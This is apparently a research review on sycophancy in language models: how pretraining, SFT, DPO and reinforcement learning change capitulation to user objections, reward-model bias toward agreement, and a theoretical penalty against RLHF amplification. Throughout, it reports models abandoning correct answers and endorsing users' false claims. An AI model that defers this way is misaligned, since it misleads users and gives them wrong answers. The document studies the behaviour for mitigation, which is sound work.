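The stages after SFT had no consistent effect on capitulation to a bare objection. In Tülu-3, capitulation was highest after SFT, and DPO lowered it. In OLMo-2, it rose with DPO and again by the final release. Preference tuning can evidently raise or lower capitulation, depending on the recipe.

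### Accuracy in the same checkpoints

Yao and colleagues also report each checkpoint's accuracy when the questions contain no suggestion. The table gives the change from base model to release in percentage points, next to the result for the bare objection.

| Lineage | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | Sharma set | Capitulation to a bare objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | +1 | +8 | +7 | +5 | Rises from SFT to release; no base measurement |
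| Llama-3.1 | +3 | +6 | +17 | +7 | Low in the base model; near 100% on the release's least firm answers |
| Tülu-3 | 0 | +1 | +7 | +4 | Low in the base model; highest after SFT, lower after DPO |
| Qwen2.5 | 0 | 0 | +6 | +2 | Higher in the release than in the base model |
| Mistral | 0 | +5 | +15 | +2 | Higher in the release, but close to the base model on the firmest answers |

Post-training made the models capitulate more, but it didn't lower their accuracy on any of the four sets, and accuracy on TruthfulQA rose considerably. Post-training changes many things at once, so this doesn't mean that capitulation helped. Some of the gains may also come from the prompt format, because the researchers gave each model its usual one, plain text for base models and chat for assistants.

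The later stages can be compared more directly because all of those checkpoints used the chat format. In Tülu-3, DPO lowered capitulation, while accuracy stayed the same on three sets and fell from 50% to 49% on TruthfulQA. In OLMo-2, capitulation rose between SFT and release, while accuracy on each set ended within one point of its starting value. These differences are within the margin of error, which is about three points on the 1,140 MMLU questions. Capitulation therefore fell in one recipe and rose in the other with almost no change in measured knowledge.

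This is good evidence against a large, unavoidable loss of multiple-choice accuracy. It provides little evidence about other possible losses, because the researchers did not measure instruction following or people's ratings at each stage. It also doesn't show which training examples changed capitulation.

Qwen2.5 Instruct had the highest accuracy on all four sets and was the best at keeping its firm answers against a named alternative. But its base model was already the most accurate of the base models, so post-training alone did not produce that combination.

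### Prompt format and the case for post-training

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy originates in post-training. They used seven kinds of misleading cue to test five base models and the assistants made from them. The cues included suggestions from the user, irrelevant facts, worked examples with wrong labels, and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model.

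Four of the five base models flipped fewer than 4% as many times as their assistants. The Llama-3.1 base model flipped 11 times, while its assistant flipped about 5,950 times. OLMo-2's flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. The exception was Qwen2.5, whose base model flipped more often than its assistant. This might be because Qwen2.5's developers had used earlier assistants to filter and write some of the pretraining data, but the researchers could not test this.

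Three months later, a follow-up by Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that comparisons in chat format can mislead because many base models barely work in that format. Four of the six base models tested answered only 11–16% of questions correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. Gupta et al. therefore repeated the comparison in plain text, which works for both kinds of model. The table shows how often each model switched to the answer a cue suggested, on questions that both versions had answered correctly.

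| Model | Base, plain text (%) | Assistant, plain text (%) | Base, chat (%) | Assistant, chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.9 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5 | 25.1 | 2.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 19.3 | 45.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8 | 7.8 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1 | 43.0 | 19.4 | 77.4 |

In chat format, post-training seems to create sycophancy in four of the models. In plain text, it clearly reduces sycophancy in four and raises it only in OLMo-2. That increase is smaller and no longer statistically significant when the researchers score written answers instead of letter probabilities. This supports Yao and colleagues' finding that base models already defer to claims in a prompt.

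The chat format may also affect Yao and colleagues' second finding. When they started the assistant's reply with the word "Answer", their base models responded to claims in the prompt much as they did in plain text. But the researchers ran the two-turn test only in chat format. A base model might keep its answer in that test because it is continuing a pattern in an unfamiliar kind of document, not because the objection has little effect on it.

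Gupta and colleagues also showed that a little training is enough to bring the behaviour into chat. They fine-tuned the Llama-3.1 base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading cue. On a fixed set of questions, the model then chose the suggested wrong answer 86–94% of the time, compared with 80% for Tülu-3's SFT checkpoint, which had been trained on 939,000 examples. Training on 200 programming examples had a similar effect. Deference in chat can therefore be a side effect of learning the assistant's role, even when training doesn't reward the model for pleasing users.

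How sycophantic an assistant becomes still depends on how it is trained. Meta's Llama-3.1 Instruct and Tülu-3 start from the same base model, yet a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 15 points less in Meta's model. In tests by Yao and colleagues, Meta's model was also at least as accurate as Tülu-3 on every question set. But it gave up nearly all of its least firm answers when a user merely objected, so a training method that limits one kind of sycophancy may not limit another.

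The final stage of reinforcement learning, which in these pipelines uses tasks with checkable answers, increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons with the preceding DPO checkpoint. In those 12, the effect of cues on the probability of the suggested answer grew by about 1 to 12 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues found no reliable fall in confidence that could explain the increases. Removing human approval from the reward evidently does not guarantee that a model will defer less.

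### Suppressing the effect inside a model

Both studies by Gupta and colleagues also tried to reduce deference by altering a finished model's internal activity. The results give an early indication of how this might harm capability. In July, they found a direction in the activity, meaning a consistent pattern of differences, that separated cases where the model followed a cue from cases where it resisted. Subtracting this direction corrected 7–20% of the errors that cues had caused in the five assistants. On the same questions without cues, the altered models kept 94–98% accuracy, compared with 99% after subtracting a random direction.

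In the October experiment, Gupta and colleagues found a larger loss of a different kind. They reduced a model's attention to the cue (the weight it gives the cue's words when computing an answer) to a tenth of the usual level. In Gemma-2-2B, this removed 75% of the extra wrong answers that a false suggestion caused, but also 76% of the accuracy that a correct suggestion added. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1 Instruct, the figures were 85% and 60%.

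An intervention that only reduces the influence of a user's suggestion does so whether the suggestion is good or bad. Training might do better, since it can include examples of both.

### Instruction data before preference tuning

*Don't Blame The Preferences* shows that the answer also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. The study followed three models whose developers published their post-training data and checkpoints: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu-3 (8 billion). Higher scores in the table mean more sycophancy. The final versions of the two larger models come after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

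| Test and model | Base (%) | SFT (%) | Preference tuning (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitulation, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Capitulation, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Capitulation, Tülu-3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreement on opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Agreement on opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Agreement on opinions, Tülu-3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
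| Social sycophancy, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social sycophancy, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social sycophancy, Tülu-3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After SFT, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increases were in social sycophancy, during SFT. The researchers also searched the training data for examples that activated a sycophancy direction in each model, and the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets in all three cases. They acknowledge that this suggests but doesn't prove that those datasets caused the behaviour.

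The capitulation scores contradict the finding that base models hold firm, since here the base models gave in most. But the two tests differ greatly. In this one, the models wrote free-form answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the user's rebuttals escalated from simple disagreement to detailed justifications and citations. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and looked only at a one-letter answer. A base model might ignore an objection without reasons but give in to a detailed argument.

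Even for a single model, the training stage that appears to cause sycophancy can depend on the test used. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 more than doubled at the DPO stage.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked sycophancy in much finer detail, across 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. They showed each model a short account of someone's conduct and wrote the model's first verdict on its behalf, either "wrong" or "acceptable". A user then disagreed or made a neutral remark. They subtracted the result for the neutral remark from the result for the disagreement, which matters because models often change a verdict without any pressure. In one late-pretraining OLMo 3 checkpoint, the average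 probability of such a change was 46%.

In most lineages, models were sycophantic before post-training began. In OLMo 3, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps during mid-training, a late part of pretraining in which its developers introduced instruction examples. In Apertus, an open multilingual model, the effect stayed low through pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). K2-Horizon was sycophantic from its first available checkpoint. Across 29 lineages, the effect typically rose or fell by 11 points between the base model and the released model.

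These results conflict with the finding that base models rarely give in when a user objects without giving a reason. Huang and Cai supplied the first verdict, so their models were not defending an answer they had reached themselves, and moral verdicts may be easier to change than factual answers. The OLMo 3 result also suggests that "base model" is no longer a clear category, because a model whose pretraining includes instruction examples may learn part of the assistant's role before post-training begins.

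Average rates of sycophancy can hide other effects of training. Huang and Cai found that models built from the same base model gave in on different questions. Tülu-3's preference-tuned checkpoint predicted which verdicts the final Tülu-3 would abandon much better than another developer's model built on the same base did. A developer who tests only the average could miss a change in which users get bad answers.

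### Sycophantic characters in pretraining

Pretraining may give a model the ability to act sycophantically without making it do so. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) had checkpoints of OLMo 3 write as a sycophantic character and as its opposite, then calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two. Adding this difference, called a direction, to the model's activity as it wrote made the output more sycophantic. They found such a direction within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early checkpoints also made the finished assistant more sycophantic. They found a similar pattern in Apertus, whose earliest available checkpoint came 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

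This fits with the early source rankings that Yao and colleagues found, and with the October finding by Gupta and colleagues that base models already contain the components behind cue-following. It doesn't show when capitulation begins. Internet text contains both flatterers and people who argue back, so a model needs to represent both to predict such text well, but this doesn't determine how often an assistant behaves like either one.

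Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that adding the sycophantic direction had less effect on OLMo 3 after DPO, which they describe as the main stage of suppression. But in Blank and colleagues' test, DPO more than doubled the same model's sycophantic agreement. A model can therefore become harder to steer towards an exaggerated sycophantic character while agreeing with users more often in ordinary use.

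### Larger models and visible reasoning

Most of these measurements come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues repeated their tests of claims in the prompt on Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. Post-training still made answers much firmer, and the influence of a user's claim did not decrease with model size. Larger models did give more weight to the professor's claim relative to the user's. The user's claim had slightly more influence than the professor's in the smallest Qwen2.5 assistant, but much less in the largest. Yao and colleagues report no comparable results for capitulation, so the stage-by-stage pattern in conversation remains untested at that size.

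Reading a single answer letter also leaves out any reasoning that a model would normally write first. Gupta and colleagues found that when Tülu-3 reasoned before answering, the share of correct arithmetic answers it lost to a cue fell from 84% to 10%, but on general-knowledge questions it fell only from 92% to 64%. Reasoning helps much more when a model can work out the answer again from the question than when it must rely on memory.

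## How preference tuning can reward agreement

Preference tuning raised sycophancy in some of these training recipes and lowered it in others. A mathematical analysis helps explain why both can happen. If raters favour responses that agree with a mistaken user, the reward model can learn that preference and tuning can amplify it. The analysis also gives the smallest change to the reward that would prevent this, which provides a theoretical estimate of what would be lost by making it.

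### Early evidence from raters

Sharma, Tong and colleagues supplied much of the early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons, on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. It was right on 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (or reward model) trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

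The researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and compared responses that agreed with the misconception to responses that corrected it. The agreeing responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the preference model usually scored the correction higher, and even on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response higher only 45% of the time. Much of the 95% therefore seems to reflect a preference for responses that give reasons.

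Crowdworkers also usually chose the correction that came with an explanation, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and were judging a conversation in which someone else held the misconception. Some may have chosen the response that agreed with the misconception because it persuaded them, not because they valued agreement.

Optimising against the Claude 2 preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the selected responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 repeated such mistakes more often and gave more feedback slanted towards the user's opinion of a text. It already did both when reinforcement learning began. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers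 to the start of each conversation that the preference model scored, it selected less sycophantic responses, so it could identify truthful answers better than its default scores suggested.

### From the reward to the trained model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising a reward increases agreement with false claims. They started from the usual aim of RLHF, to raise the expected reward without moving too far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. This is zero when two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge.

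Let x be a prompt and y a response. The starting model, which has usually been through SFT, gives y the probability π_start(y | x). The reward is r(x, y), and β is the strength of tuning, with larger values letting the model move further in pursuit of reward. The model that best meets the aim is:

π_tuned(y | x) = π_start(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Tuning multiplies each response's original probability by a weight, exp(β r(x, y)), that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the average weight over the starting model's responses, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. DPO is designed to produce the same result.

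Now suppose that the prompt contains a false claim. Let A(x, y) be 1 if the response endorses the claim and 0 if it does not. Theorem 1 of the paper gives the effect of tuning on the probability of agreement:

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(β r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's responses. It is positive when agreeing responses tend to have larger weights than the others, so tuning increases sycophancy exactly when they do. The theorem also holds for any other measurable trait of a response, such as its length.

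Because a response either agrees or doesn't, the formula simplifies to Corollary 2. Let p₁ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree and p₀ the share that do not. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average weights in those two groups.

change in agreement = p₁ p₀ (m₁ − m₀) / Z, where Z = p₁m₁ + p₀m₀

For example, suppose β = 1 and the starting model agrees with a false claim 40% of the time. The average weight is 1.5 for agreeing responses and 1.0 for the rest. Z is then 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.2, and the change is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 / 1.2 = 0.10, so tuning raises agreement from 40% to 50%.

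The product p₁p₀ makes the effect small when a model almost always or almost never agrees. With the same weights, a model that agreed 1% of the time would rise only to about 1.5%, so a biased reward has little effect on a model that puts high probability on the correct answer. But Yao and colleagues found that even base models give some weight to a user's claim, so tuning usually has some tendency to agree that it can amplify. A model that agreed 92% of the time would rise only to about 94.5%, which may partly explain why preference tuning left SmolLM3's already high agreement on opinions unchanged.

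The paper also covers best-of-N selection, in which a developer generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. For a given response, let U be the share of the starting model's responses with equal or lower reward. The change in agreement is then N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)). Increasing N has much the same effect as increasing β.

### From raters to the reward

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the difference between two responses' rewards equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Shapira and colleagues define rater bias as the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a non-agreeing one, taken over all such pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, this bias equals the mean reward of agreeing responses minus that of non-agreeing ones (Theorem 4).

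This makes it possible to calculate how a rater's preference for agreement affects the trained model. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every such pairing. Agreeing responses then receive ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more reward. With β = 1 and no other differences in reward, tuning multiplies their weight by 1.5, as in the example above, and agreement rises from 40% to 50%. With the same raters, agreement would reach 60% at β = 2 and about 84% at β = 5. Strong tuning can therefore make a model agree much more often even when raters only modestly prefer agreement.

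Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still earn less reward on average. Suppose nine-tenths of them win 60% of their comparisons, while the rest are crude flattery and win only 1%. Agreeing responses still win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so gentle tuning reduces agreement. At β = 1, agreement instead rises from 40% to about 47%, because tuning has removed the crude flattery and promoted the more convincing kind. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which agreement rises under gentle tuning but falls under strong tuning because of a few outstanding corrections. Two developers with similar raters could therefore see sycophancy move in opposite directions.

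The link between raters' bias towards agreement and the reward for agreement is weaker when the reward model predicts raters' choices imperfectly. Theorem 5 guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement only if the raters' bias is large compared with the model's error. If all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.41 is large enough for that guarantee only if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points.

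Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might favour agreement. Raters may like a response that seems supportive even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the same misconception as the user. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. The researchers offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

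### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common such reward gaps are, using factual questions in which the user had hinted at a wrong answer or had questioned the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses by instructing a model to support the user, and 64 correcting ones by instructing it to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, while correcting responses scored higher on most of them.

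Style may account for part of this result. The researchers did not control for length or tone, so a reward model that favours encouraging prose could seem to favour agreement. At least one prompt also has no factual answer: the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The researchers then used best-of-N selection on ordinary responses from a separate SFT model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had received a higher reward and fell on the others. Some match between the reward gap and the change in sycophancy was likely, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the responses. But they had measured the gap on responses that other models wrote under special instructions, and it still predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall in ordinary ones. A version of the SFT model tuned with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm,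 was also more sycophantic than the original, but that comparison involves only one pair of checkpoints and doesn't show that a reward gap caused the increase.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five open reward models, four of them recent. They used questions on which each model scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing, then added a wrong or a correct suggestion from the user and checked whether the suggested answer scored highest.

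| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user (%) | Sided with a correct user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |

A reward model can apparently favor agreement with correct users without favoring agreement with wrong ones as often. Skywork-Qwen-8B favored agreement with correct users almost as often as AllenAI's model did, but with wrong users less than half as often. It also did better on both measures than the 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same training pipeline. A better reward model might therefore reduce sycophancy without making the language model less responsive to valid corrections. Shapira and colleagues found no such benefit from larger reward models, but the three they tested also differed in design and training.

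### What human comparisons contain

A preference for agreement does no harm when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore re-examined three collections of human comparisons and judged whether each user's claim deserved agreement. The language model they used as a grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test examples. The table compares the response that raters preferred with the alternative.

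| Dataset | More agreeable (%) | Equally agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

When two responses differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% is close to the 60% in the worked example, but it includes valid claims as well as false ones. On valid factual claims, where agreement is correct, the gap was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

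On invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena users vote on answers to their own prompts, so its large gap fits the conjecture about prompt authors. But the datasets also differ in topics, responses and instructions to raters, any of which could explain the difference. The result for Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study diverse values, suggests that developers can remove much of the bias through how they collect comparisons.

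Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even warranted agreement in the data could teach a model to agree with false claims, because a model trained on many valid claims may learn a general link between agreement and reward. They did not test this by training models on the three datasets.

Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. Raters may therefore encourage some forms of social sycophancy without encouraging others.

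*Don't Blame The Preferences* gives another reason for caution in predicting a model's behaviour from its preference data. In the data for all three of its model families, chosen responses activated the sycophancy direction more strongly than rejected ones did, but preference tuning raised fewer than half of the sycophancy scores. Conversely, Blank and colleagues found that preference data with no visible agreement increased sycophancy.

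### Replacing human raters

Shapira and colleagues argue that their analysis supports using feedback based on explicit rules or from other AI models, which could avoid human raters' biases. But those models can also be biased towards agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. For each of 20 values, they trained one model on a rubric that promoted the value and another on one that promoted its opposite.

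After 1,000 steps, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. It grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, as the theory predicts for stronger tuning. However, the researchers had searched for values likely to produce this effect. With 20 random values, the differences went in both directions.

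Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, found a similar bias in a more general reward. They turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public document about how the model should behave, into separate scoring criteria. They then had language models rank responses using the constitution as guidance and estimated how much each criterion contributed to the rankings. Sycophancy received a positive weight. When the researchers penalised it instead and fine-tuned models on the highest-scoring responses, the models became much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics absent from the training data. The researchers could find and correct the error because the reward was a sum of named criteria.

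### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues also derived a penalty that would stop tuning from increasing sycophancy. They considered every model that agrees with a false claim no more often than the starting model does, and looked for the one closest to the tuned model in KL divergence. Theorem 6 shows that there is exactly one. A developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every response that endorses the false claim:

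λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}

If agreeing responses have no advantage in weight, the penalty is zero. In the worked example, the penalty is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. It reduces the average weight of agreeing responses from 1.5 to 1.0 and brings agreement from 50% back to 40%.

If the reward is 0.41 for every response that agrees and 0 for all others, the correction lowers the expected reward by about 0.04. This removes the entire gain from tuning on this prompt, because the reward depends only on whether a response agrees.

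Real rewards also reflect other qualities. Suppose half the responses in each group are clear, and clear responses earn more reward than unclear ones. The weights in this table have the same group averages as before, 1.5 and 1.0.

| Response | Weight | Starting share | Share after tuning | Share with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, clear | 2.1 | 20% | 35% | 28% |
| Agrees, unclear | 0.9 | 20% | 15% | 12% |
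| Corrects, clear | 1.4 | 30% | 35% | 42% |
| Corrects, unclear | 0.6 | 30% | 15% | 18% |

Tuning raises the share of clear responses from 50% to 70%. The penalty leaves that share at 70% and returns agreement to its pre-tuning level of 40%. The penalty lowers the expected reward by 0.04, but tuning had raised it by 0.21, so about four-fifths of the gain remains. The penalty changes the balance between agreeing and correcting responses without changing the relative probabilities within either group. In theory, a developer can therefore remove the added sycophancy and keep most of the gain from preference tuning.

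This doesn't guarantee that benchmark scores will hold, because KL divergence measures how far probabilities move, regardless of whether answers get better or worse. The derivation also assumes that training can change the responses to one prompt without affecting any other. Under that assumption, a penalty on false claims can't alter an ordinary MMLU answer. But a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the penalty could have side effects elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, and they leave measuring its benefits over cruder methods to future work.

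The correction also only prevents an increase in sycophancy, so the model in the example still endorses the false claim 40% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take a penalty of about 2.2 and lower expected reward by 0.16. It would also move the model about 18 times as far from the tuned one, in KL divergence, as the correction does. So even in theory, the size of these effects depends on how much sycophancy the developer wants to remove.

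A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement at its starting level. This penalty will be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

A penalty for endorsing false claims needs a reliable way to tell when a claim is false and when a response endorses it. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can endorse a belief through emphasis or omission. Training against a flawed detector may teach the model to exploit the detector's errors. Detectors can still work well enough to be useful. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, reduced slanted feedback with a penalty based on a reward model's internal activity. Gaebler and colleagues instead compared each response with new ones generated after removing the user's opinion from the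 prompt. This separates the opinion's influence from agreement the model would have shown anyway, but it requires generating extra responses for each one scored.

A detector that can't distinguish true claims from false ones would also penalise warranted agreement. Suppose a model agrees with a true claim 80% of the time, and tuning with the same weights as before would raise this to about 86%. The penalty would hold it at 80%. Fein and colleagues met a similar problem when they tried to remove the agreement signal from reward models. Subtracting a single direction from a model's internal activity reduced biases towards length and confident wording with little loss of accuracy. But they could not reduce support for wrong users without also reducing support for correct ones or causing other harm.

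## Changing the preference data in open training recipes

Anyone can use the open recipes for OLMo 3 and Tülu-3 to test whether different preference data would reduce sycophancy, by rerunning the DPO stage with different response pairs and keeping the rest of the training the same. Blank and colleagues did this in August 2026 and found that capitulation depends heavily on which models wrote the responses.

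### Two ways to build preference pairs

For Tülu-3, a pool of language models answered about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen response, and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed a cheaper method that doesn't use a judge to compare responses. One teacher model writes every chosen response, and a weaker teacher, usually a smaller model from the same family, writes every rejected response. The developer assumes that the larger model usually gives the better answer. In the paper's best dataset, GPT-4o judged the chosen response better in 80.5% of the pairs.

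Delta learning is named for the difference, or delta, between the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen response can be worse than what the model being trained already writes. Geng and colleagues counted the bold section headings in responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which averaged 5.9. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, because the model learned to favor more headings rather than to aim for three.

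Geng and colleagues also proved a result for a much simpler model, a logistic regression classifier. Let α₀, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher match the ideal classifier, where 1 is a perfect match. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers. Its accuracy can improve if:

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap

The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers points towards errors the student already makes. It is usually tiny in a model with many parameters, so the student improves even when both teachers are weaker than the student. But the guarantee covers only overall accuracy. The student moves towards everything that distinguishes the stronger teacher from the weaker one, which could include unwanted behaviour.

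The Allen Institute for AI used both methods for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 assistant. Its DPO data has about 125,000 delta-learning pairs, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. Another 125,000 pairs come from a pool of 23 models with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and 10,000 are longer conversations. Other developers have started to reuse such data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on OLMo 3's pairs of reasoning traces, which come from the same two Qwen models.

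### How the data changes capitulation

Blank and colleagues used 1,000 MMLU questions that all 49 model versions in their study had answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or claiming to have checked a textbook, but never named another answer. The capitulation rates below are averages over the 11 objections.

OLMo 3's rate rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO, and was 33.0% after the final reinforcement learning stage. After DPO, one wording of the objection changed no answers and another changed 92% of them.

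To find the cause, Blank and colleagues reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint with different data. In the table, "A over B" means model A wrote the chosen responses and model B the rejected ones. The last column shows how often the model gave no readable answer letter on MMLU, which counts as an error.

| Preference data | Capitulation (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) | No readable letter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
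| None (SFT checkpoint) | 12.5 | 56.3 | 1.9 |
| OLMo 3's full mixture | 31.6 | 57.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1 | 57.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1 | 57.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B over Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 39.3 | 21.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B over OLMo-2-7B | 11.9 | 57.6 | 0.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B over OLMo-2-32B | 17.9 | 55.2 | 4.4 |

The delta-learning pairs alone produced more capitulation than the full mixture, and the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the mixture's increase. (The paper reports 35% for the delta-learning pairs in its main text and 38.1% in its appendix.) Reversing the labels on the delta-learning pairs almost eliminated capitulation. The prompts and responses were unchanged, so the increase comes from which response in each pair was labeled as preferred.

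Tülu-3 showed the same pattern. DPO on its original GPT-judged data lowered the capitulation rate from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had the two Qwen3 models write new responses, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%. OLMo 3's full mixture raised it to 28.6%.

These increases appeared only with objections that named no alternative answer. With six other objections that named a wrong answer, OLMo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, so DPO had little room to raise the rate. Tülu-3 gave in about equally often after DPO with the original responses (61.2%) and with the new ones (59.7%). These results may help explain why *Don't Blame The Preferences*, which used rebuttals with detailed arguments, found only a small increase in OLMo 3 at the DPO stage.

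### What passes from the teachers to the student

Blank and colleagues also tested the teachers themselves. The table shows how often each one gave up a correct answer.

| Teacher | Objection with no alternative (%) | Objection naming a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.7 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.2 | 97.2 |
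| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.3 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9 | 75.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.4 | 97.7 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 27.1 | 53.2 |

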